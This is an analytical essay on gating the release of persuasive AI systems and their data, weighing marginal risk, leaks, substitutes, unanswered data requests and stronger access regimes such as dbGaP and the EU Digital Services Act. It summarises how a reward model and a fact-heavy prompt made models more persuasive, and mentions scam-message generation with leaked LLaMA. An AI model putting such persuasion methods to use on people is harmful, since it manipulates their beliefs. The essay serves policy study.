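*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of marginal risk for open models. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which openly released weights increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Basdevant and colleagues point to an earlier policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, that recommended thinking about openness this way. Kapoor and colleagues turned the recommendation into a procedure.

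The procedure has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences already exist. The last three steps are to present evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the result. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and voice-cloning scams, against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six aren't necessarily wrong, but none of them shows on its own that open models had increased the risk.

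The marginal risk of releasing a model openly depends heavily on the misuse in question. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who hadn't consented. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could now tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill could use the result. Nobody could recall the weights in either case, but the existing substitutes were better in the first. Such judgements also become outdated as models change, and the first was about the models of early 2024.

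An analyst can compare a release with older technology, a closed model, or a more restricted release of the same system. The last comparison is the useful one for a team considering a gate, because the team needs to know what the people it turns away would do instead. Kapoor and colleagues add that restricted access isn't automatically safe, so the comparison has to include the ways the restriction fails.

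By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) then proposed a way to quantify that risk. Analysts break a harmful scenario into steps and estimate each step for a world without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert opinion. They estimate the same steps again with language models, and the difference is the marginal risk. A persuasion team could supply part of this calculation because it knows how far its system changes minds, but it would struggle to estimate how often people would use the system to do harm. The historical record offers little help. *How do AI models persuade?* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2025) reports little evidence so far of malicious AI persuasion at scale.

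A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's risk can change with its surroundings even if its abilities don't. Some work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and the others at Concordia AI, which works on AI safety. They count large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the areas that need red lines, meaning outcomes that developers must not accept. Because developers can't add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded, Tse, Galeev and colleagues want developers to respond to warning signs earlier than they would with a hosted model.

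The method has a further weakness when many teams use it in turn. Each team can compare its release with the previous one, conclude correctly that it adds little, and publish, but after ten such releases the total risk may have grown a lot. A fixed baseline would reveal this. OpenAI uses one in its Preparedness Framework when it asks whether a harm was already possible with the tools of about 2021. But a fixed baseline measures how much the world has changed, and a team deciding about one artefact can't undo what others have released, so today's substitutes are the right comparison for that decision.

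### A worked example

A gate stops a would-be misuser only if that person has no usable substitute, doesn't get a leaked copy, and doesn't win approval by mistake. If the three are independent, the share of attempts that the gate stops is

P = (1 − s)(1 − l)(1 − w)

Here s is the share of misusers who can use a substitute, l is the chance that a misuser gets a leaked copy, and w is the chance that the gatekeeper wrongly approves a misuser. The figures below are invented and start from l = 10% and w = 5%.

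| Situation | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|
| No substitute exists | 85.5% |
| Nine in ten misusers can use a substitute | 8.55% |
| Nine in ten can use a substitute, but there are no leaks or wrongful approvals | 10% |
| Eight in ten can use a substitute | 17.1% |

When most misusers have a substitute, better security and stricter vetting hardly help. Perfecting both raises the share of misusers the gate stops from 8.55% to only 10%. But the gate's effect doubles if another 10% of misusers find the substitute too hard to use. A team therefore learns more by testing the substitutes than by improving its application form.

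Independence is a questionable assumption. A fraudster skilled enough to adapt a substitute is probably also better at finding a leaked copy or faking a university affiliation. In that case, most people who get past the gate could have used a substitute instead, and the true figure is closer to 10% than to 8.55%. But people without a substitute have more reason to keep trying, which would lower the figure.

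The formula also counts attempts instead of harm. The people a gate stops are likely to be the least capable, since the others have alternatives. The formula also treats a substitute as either usable or not, but a poor one may give someone half the ability.

The formula also leaves out the burden the gate places on everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own procedure, which has no way of weighing the risks of a release against its benefits. If a gate stops eight or nine misusers in a hundred and makes every honest researcher wait a month, the team still has to decide whether the gate is worthwhile.

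### Two ways to make a model more persuasive

A study published in *Science* in December 2025 offers a test, because the researchers measured the effects of both training data and a written prompt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade people in the UK on 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants across three experiments, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

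The training route used a reward model. The team cut each of 56,283 earlier conversations into partial ones, ending after the first exchange, the second and so on. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each part how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In new conversations, a second model, which didn't have to be modified, wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

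A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters moved opinion by 5.7 points on a 100-point scale without the reward model and by 8.6 points with it. OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024, a far larger model, moved opinion by 8.3 points in the same experiment. The reward model added an average of 2.32 points across the small Llama and one with 405 billion parameters, but only 0.63 points for commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

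The other route is prompting, which needs no training. In each conversation, the persuading model followed one of eight prompts. The most effective was an instruction to act as a canvasser who leads with facts, research findings and information the person is unlikely to know. It was 2.29 points more effective than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The two gains are almost identical, but they come from different comparisons. The 2.32 is from two open models in one experiment, while the 2.29 is an average over all three experiments and many more models. A persuader can also use the prompt and the reward model together. The reward model chose among replies written under the same prompt, so its benefit was in addition to the prompt's. In the conversations the team expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and use of personal information, the average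 effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations.

A gate on the conversations may slow down someone who wants to train a reward model, but it can't affect someone who only writes a prompt. If the aim is to keep people from obtaining persuasive AI, the gate covers only the harder of the two routes.

Restricting the prompt would not close the second route. Chen and colleagues gave the same fact-heavy prompt to newer models in August and November 2025 and found no overall gain over a plain request to persuade. With the plain prompt, the August models raised support for an immigration policy by 21 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. In November, GPT-5 won over 20.4% of people with the plain prompt and 11% with the fact-heavy one, after subtracting the change in a comparison group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with the fact-heavy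 prompt.

Someone who copied the prompt from the *Science* study into GPT-5 would thus have made it less persuasive. Such a prompt is closely tied to the models it was written for and may be useless within months. But the tactics in a prompt that contains a whole scam playbook would be useful with any capable model.

### What the researchers released

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues released part of what others would need to follow the first route and more than enough to follow the second.

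| Artefact | Status |
|---|---|
| Aggregated data and analysis code | Public, on GitHub and the Open Science Framework |
| Prompts for all eight strategies | Printed in full in the supplement |
| Method for training the reward model | Described step by step in the supplement |
| Raw conversations | Withheld for privacy, with a note to check the project's GitHub page for current access |
| Weights of the tuned Llama models and the reward model | Not mentioned in the data statement |

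The team could hardly have published the reward model's weights, because it made the model by tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights. The team warns that people with little computing power could use its methods to build highly persuasive systems and get around the safeguards on commercial models. But in the experiment, a large commercial model scored every set of candidate replies from the small Llama. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to train an open model to do the scoring, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

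In their data statement, the researchers give privacy as their only reason for withholding the conversations, even though they had just shown that the conversations could make a model more persuasive. An overlapping group cites the risk of misuse in the 2026 study of AI against expert persuaders.

Without access to the gated conversations, someone who wants to repeat the training has to collect their own. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so collecting 56,283 of them takes about 8,400 hours of people's time. At an illustrative £10 an hour, that costs £84,000, before the time spent on surveys. The gate therefore mainly deters misusers with small budgets, such as a lone fraudster, who would be unlikely to pay that much, while a government or a large company easily could.

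### Substitutes for the conversations

Someone who wants to misuse persuasive AI might not need to collect any data. In January 2026 Julian Burmester posted PersuaRealSim, an imitation of Twitter built for a master's thesis, in which AI bots try to change the beliefs of other AI agents. A separate model, the persuasion judge, estimates how far each message shifts an agent's belief. Burmester trained it on 46,846 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The threads record whether anyone's mind changed. Anyone can download the judge, the code and the results of 36 simulation runs.

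The judge does roughly the same job as the reward model, and its training set is nearly as large, so someone could use it to rank a chatbot's candidate replies and send the best one. It is unclear whether this would work, because Burmester used the judge to update simulated beliefs, not to persuade people. The judge also learned from forum users who had asked for counter-arguments and often got long written ones, while the reward model learned from short exchanges with people who had agreed to a survey. Researchers could find out whether the judge can replace the reward model by attaching each to the same small Llama and testing both on people.

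The records from DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with conspiracy believers, are a second possible source of data. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) covers 2,044 believers with complete ratings from before and after their conversation. That is less than a twentieth of the number of conversations used to build the reward model, and all of them are about one kind of belief. The dataset might help to test a scoring model, but it is probably too small to train a good one.

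The most dangerous users may already have the best data. The operators of a scam compound keep their chats with victims and know which victims paid. Those records are surely more useful for fraud than a survey of British opinions on tax or transport, and a gate on academic data doesn't restrict their use.

Distillation is a way to copy an ability without the original data or weights. A developer collects a strong model's output and trains a weaker model to imitate it. If this worked well for persuasion, anyone with access to a persuasive hosted model could turn a small open model into a rough copy of it.

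The *Science* study includes a test of something very similar. The team took about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from its first experiment, excluding those by its six weakest models, and trained both Llama models to imitate them. The training raised persuasiveness by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero, but it increased the share of true claims by nearly five percentage points. The models seem to have learned the style and reliability of the better persuaders but not what made them persuasive.

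Copying successful conversations achieved almost nothing, whereas the reward model, which learned from both successes and failures, worked. Transcripts without any record of their effect may therefore be less useful for misuse than they look, which matters when a team decides which records to protect. But one failed attempt with 9,000 examples is weak evidence against distillation in general. Developers who distil a whole model can collect far more output than that, and they copy its general abilities, which may make the copy somewhat persuasive.

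### How far behind open models are

The most obvious substitute for a gated persuasive AI system is a good general-purpose model with public weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that consistently found such models to be 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

That figure is for capabilities in general, not for persuasion, and the gap may have changed since those studies.

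General ability is also a poor guide to persuasiveness among the leading models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no reliable link between persuasiveness and the computing power used in training among models that their developers had tuned commercially. GPT-4o as of March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok-3 at 9.1, although both are thought to be much larger. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model, even though its developer had reported that it scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge. An open model that is months behind the leading models on benchmarks could therefore match them on persuasion, or be even further behind.

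In the first experiment of the *Science* study, Qwen1.5-72B-chat, which Alibaba released with public weights in early 2024, moved opinion by 8.3 points without any extra training from the researchers. GPT-4o of August 2024 moved it by 8.2, so the public model didn't lag behind OpenAI's in this comparison. The reward model therefore gave a model small enough for a laptop an ability that people with better hardware could already download.

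Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which confines their misuse to well-resourced groups. If small models can be made as persuasive as large ones, that barrier disappears, and the conversations needed to train them become more sensitive. But withholding those conversations achieves less as models improve through ordinary progress. OpenAI's routine updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 raised its persuasiveness by about three points, slightly more than the reward model added to the small Llama.

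If the substitute is a hosted model, the provider can at least ban people who misuse it, though it won't always recognise them. Kapoor and colleagues observed that using a closed model to look for software flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so the provider has to distinguish bad users from good ones who type similar things. Persuasion presents the same difficulty, because a charity's fundraiser and a fraudster may both ask for a warmer message.

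### The decisions that remain

A gate on the remaining artefacts can still decide some things after part of a project becomes public. In the first two columns of the table, the team has published its code or its weights and gated everything else. In the third, another developer has released a comparable model.

| Does the gate still decide… | Code public | Weights public | Comparable model public |
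|---|---|---|---|
| who can run the system? | Yes, if it needs its own weights. No, if it runs on a model anyone can use. | Hardly. Users need hardware and some skill. | Only for this exact system. Others can build a similar one. |
| who can retrain it? | Yes. The weights and training data are still gated. | Partly. Anyone can alter the model, but not with the team's data. | Partly. Others can train their model on different data. |
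| who can reproduce a result? | Yes, if the analysis needs gated data. | Partly. Outsiders can run new tests, but can't recheck the old ones. | Yes. A different model can't confirm what the first one did. |
| who can read private conversations? | Yes | Mostly. A model may repeat parts of its training data. | Yes |
| when others get the ability? | Yes, until someone rebuilds the missing parts. | No, for the model. Yes, for anything that needs the data. | No, for similar abilities. |

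Whether someone can run a system from its code alone depends on the model it uses. Nobody could run Cicero from its code without the password to the weights, but the romance-scam agent ran on a commercial model that anyone can pay to use. For an agent like that, a gate on the code mostly determines who has to spend time rebuilding it, and that time shrinks as AI gets better at writing software.

The row on reproducing results matters because public substitutes don't help critics check a published analysis. Chen and colleagues' test of the fact-heavy prompt on new models was useful, but it couldn't show whether the original analysis was right. The *Science* study's explanation of why AI persuades depends largely on how many factual claims each conversation contained. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 of these claims, and a version of it with web search judged whether they were true. Two professional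 fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages and largely agreed with it. An outsider who suspects that the software miscounted needs the original conversations, which no public model can supply.

A misuser and a critic therefore want the same file for different reasons, and only the misuser can use a substitute. As substitutes improve, a gate meant to prevent misuse stops fewer misusers but obstructs critics as much as before, which is an argument for relaxing it over time.

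A gate can still protect participants' privacy after code or comparable models are public. Participants in the *Science* study explained their political views in their own words and gave their age, education, party and trust in AI. The team could let approved researchers recheck the claim counts on a secure server without giving them a copy of the data.

Substitutes most directly affect decisions about timing. If a persuader's advantage comes from the general-purpose model it runs on, an open model may match it within months, so a gate gains that much time at best. An advantage that comes from the team's own conversations could last longer, since the arrival of comparable data doesn't depend on anyone else's release schedule. In either case, the delay is useful only if someone acts during it, for example by training a filter or warning the companies whose models the system uses. A team that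 gates an artefact to gain time should say which defence it is waiting for and set a date to test the substitutes again.

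## When the assumptions behind a gate fail

A team can have a good reason to gate an artefact and still run a gate that doesn't work. Request-based release depends on five assumptions. If any of them is false, the gate lets misusers in, keeps honest researchers out, or does both.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The holder answers requests | Honest researchers get nothing |
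| The holder can tell good applicants from bad ones | The holder admits misusers, refuses honest researchers, or both |
| Recipients keep the artefact to themselves | Misusers get it without applying |
| Someone maintains the gate | Requests go unanswered, or everyone gets in |
| The paper doesn't already give away what the gate protects | Misusers rebuild the artefact, while critics still have to ask for the original |

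### Unanswered requests

Many researchers promise in their papers to share data "on request", and others have repeatedly tested that promise by asking. These tests cover science in general, especially medicine and psychology, rather than persuasion research.

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* reports the largest test. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) went through every article that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019 and wrote to the authors who had said they would share their data. They also asked these authors to consent to join a study, which may have put some off.

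For *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021) examined 875 articles from *Nature* and *Science* and contacted authors whose data they couldn't get otherwise. Hussey (2025), in *Data is not available upon request*, wrote to everyone who had recently published work using one psychological test. Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026) made an easier request in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, asking brain-imaging researchers mostly for unpublished summary results rather than raw data about individuals.

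Another test, *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (2025), asked review authors for the data and code from their reviews of medical treatments. A further test, *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024), tried to recover datasets and tools from earlier studies in software engineering, the field closest to AI.

| Test | Requests or authors | Replied | Supplied something useful |
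|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 7% |
| *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results* | 118 | 23% | 19% |
| Hussey | 52 articles | 83% | 27% |
| Müller and colleagues | 377 | 52% | 29% |
| Tedersoo and colleagues | 310 | 59% | 39% |
| *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* | 40 | 75% | 53% |

*A framework for linking literature-based knowledge integration and infrastructure-supported knowledge integration* (2026) reports the newest result, which is among the worst. Requests for data and code got no reply for 30 of the 37 studies it covers, and produced reusable data and code for only one.

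Some published data-sharing rates look higher than they should. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, asked 419 medical authors whether they were able and willing to share data, but didn't request any. Forty-three said yes, about 10% of those contacted. The paper reports that 31% "provided access", a figure based only on the authors who replied.

A promise to share seems to make little difference. Authors whose papers in *Nature* or *Science* offered data on request supplied it 42.3% of the time, compared with 38.3% for papers without that offer. In Hussey's sample, authors shared data for three of the 18 articles with a promise and eight of the 31 with no data statement. Neither difference is statistically significant. A reader therefore can't treat "available on request" in a persuasion paper as access until someone has requested and received the artefact.

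Researchers who refused to share data with Tedersoo and colleagues mostly gave practical reasons. About 29% said they lacked the time to look for the data, 28% said they had lost it, and 23% mentioned privacy or the law. A team that gates an artefact because it is dangerous may look after it better. But it also has more reason to ignore requests, since a researcher faces no penalty for leaving an email unanswered and could face a scandal for approving a fraudster.

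Persistence helped the software team, which got artefacts from 13 of 35 authors in its first round and from 21 of 40 after a second. On average, authors took 24 days to reply and another 29 to deliver, so an evaluator with four weeks to check a conference paper would run out of time.

### Telling applicants apart

For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) posed as students about to start a PhD and requested data from 1,634 authors who had published in *PNAS* or a *Nature* journal and had promised data on request. They wrote from Gmail accounts and varied the invented students' names, universities and countries.

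Of these authors, 226 (14%) sent data to the invented students or offered to. They had little reason to be suspicious, because sharing ordinary scientific data rarely endangers anyone. But nothing in the email proved who had sent it, so a fraudster could have written the same one.

The experiment also suggests that some authors judged applicants by their names. Among authors who opened the email, students at US universities were 7 percentage points less likely to get a reply if they had a Chinese name. This evidence is tentative because the researchers had planned to test for bias in willingness to share, not in replies, and they didn't find the bias they had predicted. The university's prestige made no clear difference. If the result on names is right, authors ignored some applicants because of their names and offered data to others, although they could have discovered that the applicants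 were fictitious.

Granting access only to applicants one knows is a better safeguard against fake identities, but it shuts out strangers. When Müller and colleagues sent their requests, the odds of a reply were about eight times higher if someone on their team knew the author. Dollman's route to the DebunkBot website data, through a meeting at a panel discussion, fits this pattern. A researcher from a small university or another continent may be just as trustworthy but has fewer such meetings.

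Even a fairly accurate vetting process refuses many honest applicants if misusers are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to use a persuasive agent, ten of them plan to misuse it, and the vetting team judges nine in ten applicants of each kind correctly. The team stops nine misusers and admits one, but it also refuses 99 honest applicants, or 11 for every misuser it stops. A stricter team might catch the last misuser, but it would refuse more honest applicants. An appeal process would reduce the number wrongly refused, because honest applicants could supply further evidence.

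OpenAI avoided most of this problem with GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, by choosing a few organisations instead of vetting many individuals. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes partnerships with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Each partner was studying a stated question, such as how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. OpenAI gave partners the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure way to query it, or both. The negotiations were long, so this method excluded nearly every researcher who might have had a useful question.

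### Copies that recipients pass on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Within days, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy.

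Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the general public but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Researchers who respected Meta's terms still had to apply and wait for a decision, but the gate no longer kept the model from people who ignored those terms.

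In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak. They reported that LLaMA would write a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money to get out of trouble, and that ChatGPT refused to write one. They also cited people who had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which resembles the early stage of a romance scam. The letter mostly describes harms the senators expected, and it mentions no actual fraud committed with the model.

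The senators' questions were about the assumptions behind the gate. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from passing the weights on. They also asked whether Meta had considered a hosted model or a sandbox. Meta later released LLaMA's successors for general download, so in the long run the leak mainly let outsiders use such models without permission sooner.

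Stable Diffusion's leak affected access for an even shorter time. Stability AI offered the image generator's weights to researchers first and promised a public release "soon" in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The developers restricted the weights to academic research to prevent misuse and harm, according to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* reports that the weights leaked in August 2022, before the planned release, and that people used them to make pornographic fakes of celebrities.

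The people in those images were harmed, but a perfect gate would have delayed the harm by days at most, because Stability AI released the model publicly that month. It did so even though the leak had shown how some people would use the model. The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer, so few people lacked the equipment.

The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each one has the same small chance q of passing the artefact on, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

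L = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights (q = 0.1%), the chance of at least one leak is 0.4% with four recipients, as in OpenAI's partnerships, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% figure is invented, and a hidden mark in each copy might lower it by making people more careful. But a team that lets every qualified researcher download the weights, to be fair to applicants, also accepts a high risk of a leak.

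The conflict is milder when recipients work on the team's server. A dishonest user can still copy what appears on the screen, which may be enough to expose a participant's confession. Copying a large model that way is much harder.

### Gates that nobody looks after

A gate usually needs to last longer than the project that created it. Hussey asked for data from articles no more than five years old, and he already couldn't reach some of the corresponding authors, even for articles published within the past year. Two of the researchers who replied were on maternity leave, one had retired and three had left academia. Another 16 redirected him to a co-author. Some authors agreed to share their data and then said they could do so only through a university platform that didn't yet exist.

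The contact address printed in a paper is unreliable. When Müller and colleagues sent the brain-imaging requests, the odds of a reply were less than half as high from the printed address as from another address they had found. They suspect this is because the contact is often a junior researcher, who soon moves to another university and loses the old account. They suggest a shared laboratory address, more than one contact, and ORCID, a permanent identifier that stays with a researcher across jobs. None of these helps if everyone who knows the data has left research.

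Ownership can also become unclear. When the software team asked around, it found that five of the artefacts belonged to people it hadn't thought of contacting. This means only a few more emails if the artefact is a harmless dataset, but if it is a persuasive agent, the person approving requests may not know who else has a copy.

Tedersoo and colleagues estimate that data available from authors on request disappears at 5.9% a year, compared with 3.5% for data available without asking. At those rates, half of the on-request data would be gone after about 12 years, and half of the openly available data after about 20. The estimate compares older papers with newer ones, so some of the apparent loss may reflect weaker sharing habits in the past. Still, a gate adds a way to lose access, because the person who controls a file may be impossible to find even if the file survives.

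A neglected gate stays shut if someone has to approve each request by hand. If the website approves requests automatically, the gate stays open, and nobody notices a suspicious applicant or removes a participant who withdraws consent. A gate can also close on schedule. Meta accepted proposals for access to Cicero's conversations for only about three months.

A team could deal with much of this when it publishes by naming an institution, not a person, as the holder and saying what happens when the funding ends. A conference could also test the gate before relying on it by having an evaluator apply through the public route. If the evaluator gets no answer within a month, the artefact is in effect withheld, even if the paper says access is available.

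### Papers that give the method away

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

By then, outsiders had built their own version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling reproduced many of the largest model's results. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and collected their own training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Their model predicted text about as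 well as OpenAI's on most of the test collections.

The students had tried several times to get further details from OpenAI's researchers, without success. They were unsure whether they had filtered the text in the same way, but went ahead anyway. They then published their model, arguing that many other people could do the same and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

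Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had also replicated the model, announced that he would publish his version. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* describes this as deliberate defiance of OpenAI. Leahy decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, but this had little effect on access once the Brown students had published. When a paper makes replication feasible, a gate lasts only until one capable outsider posts the result, and people who could never have trained the model themselves can then download it.

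Solaiman and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, similarly concluded that "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on secrecy, was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2 because motivated people could replicate the results. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports no strong evidence of misuse up to that point. The company had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. It monitored public forums, so it would probably have missed misuse by a government or a careful criminal group.

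Warning that a model is too dangerous to release can attract the interest of people who couldn't have built it themselves. OpenAI's announcement drew some of the attention the company was worried about. The team thought people on these forums were discussing misuse because of the press coverage, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those people also seemed to know little about machine learning.

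The staged release was still useful. It gave OpenAI and its partners at least six months before the Brown students published, and they used that time to study bias and how to detect machine-written text. In May OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four versions, so others could train detectors on text from models they couldn't run. Nobody can tell how much misuse the delay prevented, since OpenAI found so little of it afterwards.

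OpenAI withheld its training data, which prompted two Brown students to collect their own text and release it as OpenWebText. The dataset became a standard resource, and in April 2023 it was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

A persuasion paper can make gated material even easier to reproduce than the GPT-2 paper did, because an agent that runs on a commercial chatbot needs no $50,000 training run. Conversations are harder to reproduce, since a reader who knows how a team collected them still has to recruit people. It is therefore usually safe to assume that the paper doesn't undermine a gate on conversations, but this is a poor assumption for prompts and agent code.

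### Stronger gates

Two public schemes address some of these weaknesses by taking the decision about access away from the researcher or company that produced the data. One is dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) repository of data linking people's genes to their health. The other is the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

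| | dbGaP | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of NIH staff | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Main criteria | A senior researcher, an institution that co-signs, and a purpose that the participants' consent allows | A research organisation, independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, secure handling, and a study of risks to the EU that needs the data |
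| Deadline | None in law | 80 working days for the regulator; the platform then has 15 days to ask for changes |
| After a refusal | The applicant can revise the request and try again | The applicant can use national complaint or court procedures |
| Penalty | NIH can suspend or end access | The regulator can end a researcher's access; platforms risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

dbGaP shows that a strict gate can still serve many people. In 2014 NIH reported that the repository had given 2,221 investigators access to data from 304 studies, leading to 924 publications. The committees ask a narrower question than whether an applicant is a good person. They check whether the planned research fits what the participants agreed to, which they can do from documents. The applicant's institution shares responsibility, so an invented student with a Gmail account wouldn't get far. Recipients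 also promise not to try to identify anyone or pass the data on, and they have to renew their access every year.

Genetics also shows that published results can reveal who took part in a study. For some years, NIH published summary statistics from genetic studies openly online because it assumed that averages over hundreds of people were anonymous. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could use such statistics to work out whether that person had taken part. NIH moved the statistics behind the gate, then made most of them public again in 2018 after judging the risk to be low. A team studying persuasion faces a simpler version of this problem if it breaks its results down by age, country and party, because a group may contain a single person whom a colleague would recognise.

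Strong gates can also exclude whole groups of people. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled-access data because of US security concerns. A rule like this is easy to apply and needs no judgement about individuals. But it keeps out every honest geneticist at those institutions, and does nothing to stop someone at an American university from misusing the data.

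The Digital Services Act is tougher on the holder. A platform can't ignore a request that the regulator has approved. It can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative. The regulator then decides within 15 days. The platform therefore can't reject researchers for criticizing it. A holder that obstructs researchers also risks a fine. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data from the site, though that case fell under a separate rule that doesn't require the same vetting.

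The scheme for non-public data began only in late October 2025. Many of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so much of the work falls on one regulator. 80 working days is about four months, so a researcher studying manipulation in an election campaign may get the data after the vote. Regulators can require researchers to work in a secure environment, which protects the people in the data better than a download but slows some kinds of analysis.

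Neither scheme covers the files of a university team that has built a persuasive chatbot, and such a team could hardly set up its own scheme for one dataset. It could still copy the easier features, such as a published deadline and a requirement that an institution sign for each applicant. A permanent decision-maker outside the team would be harder to provide.
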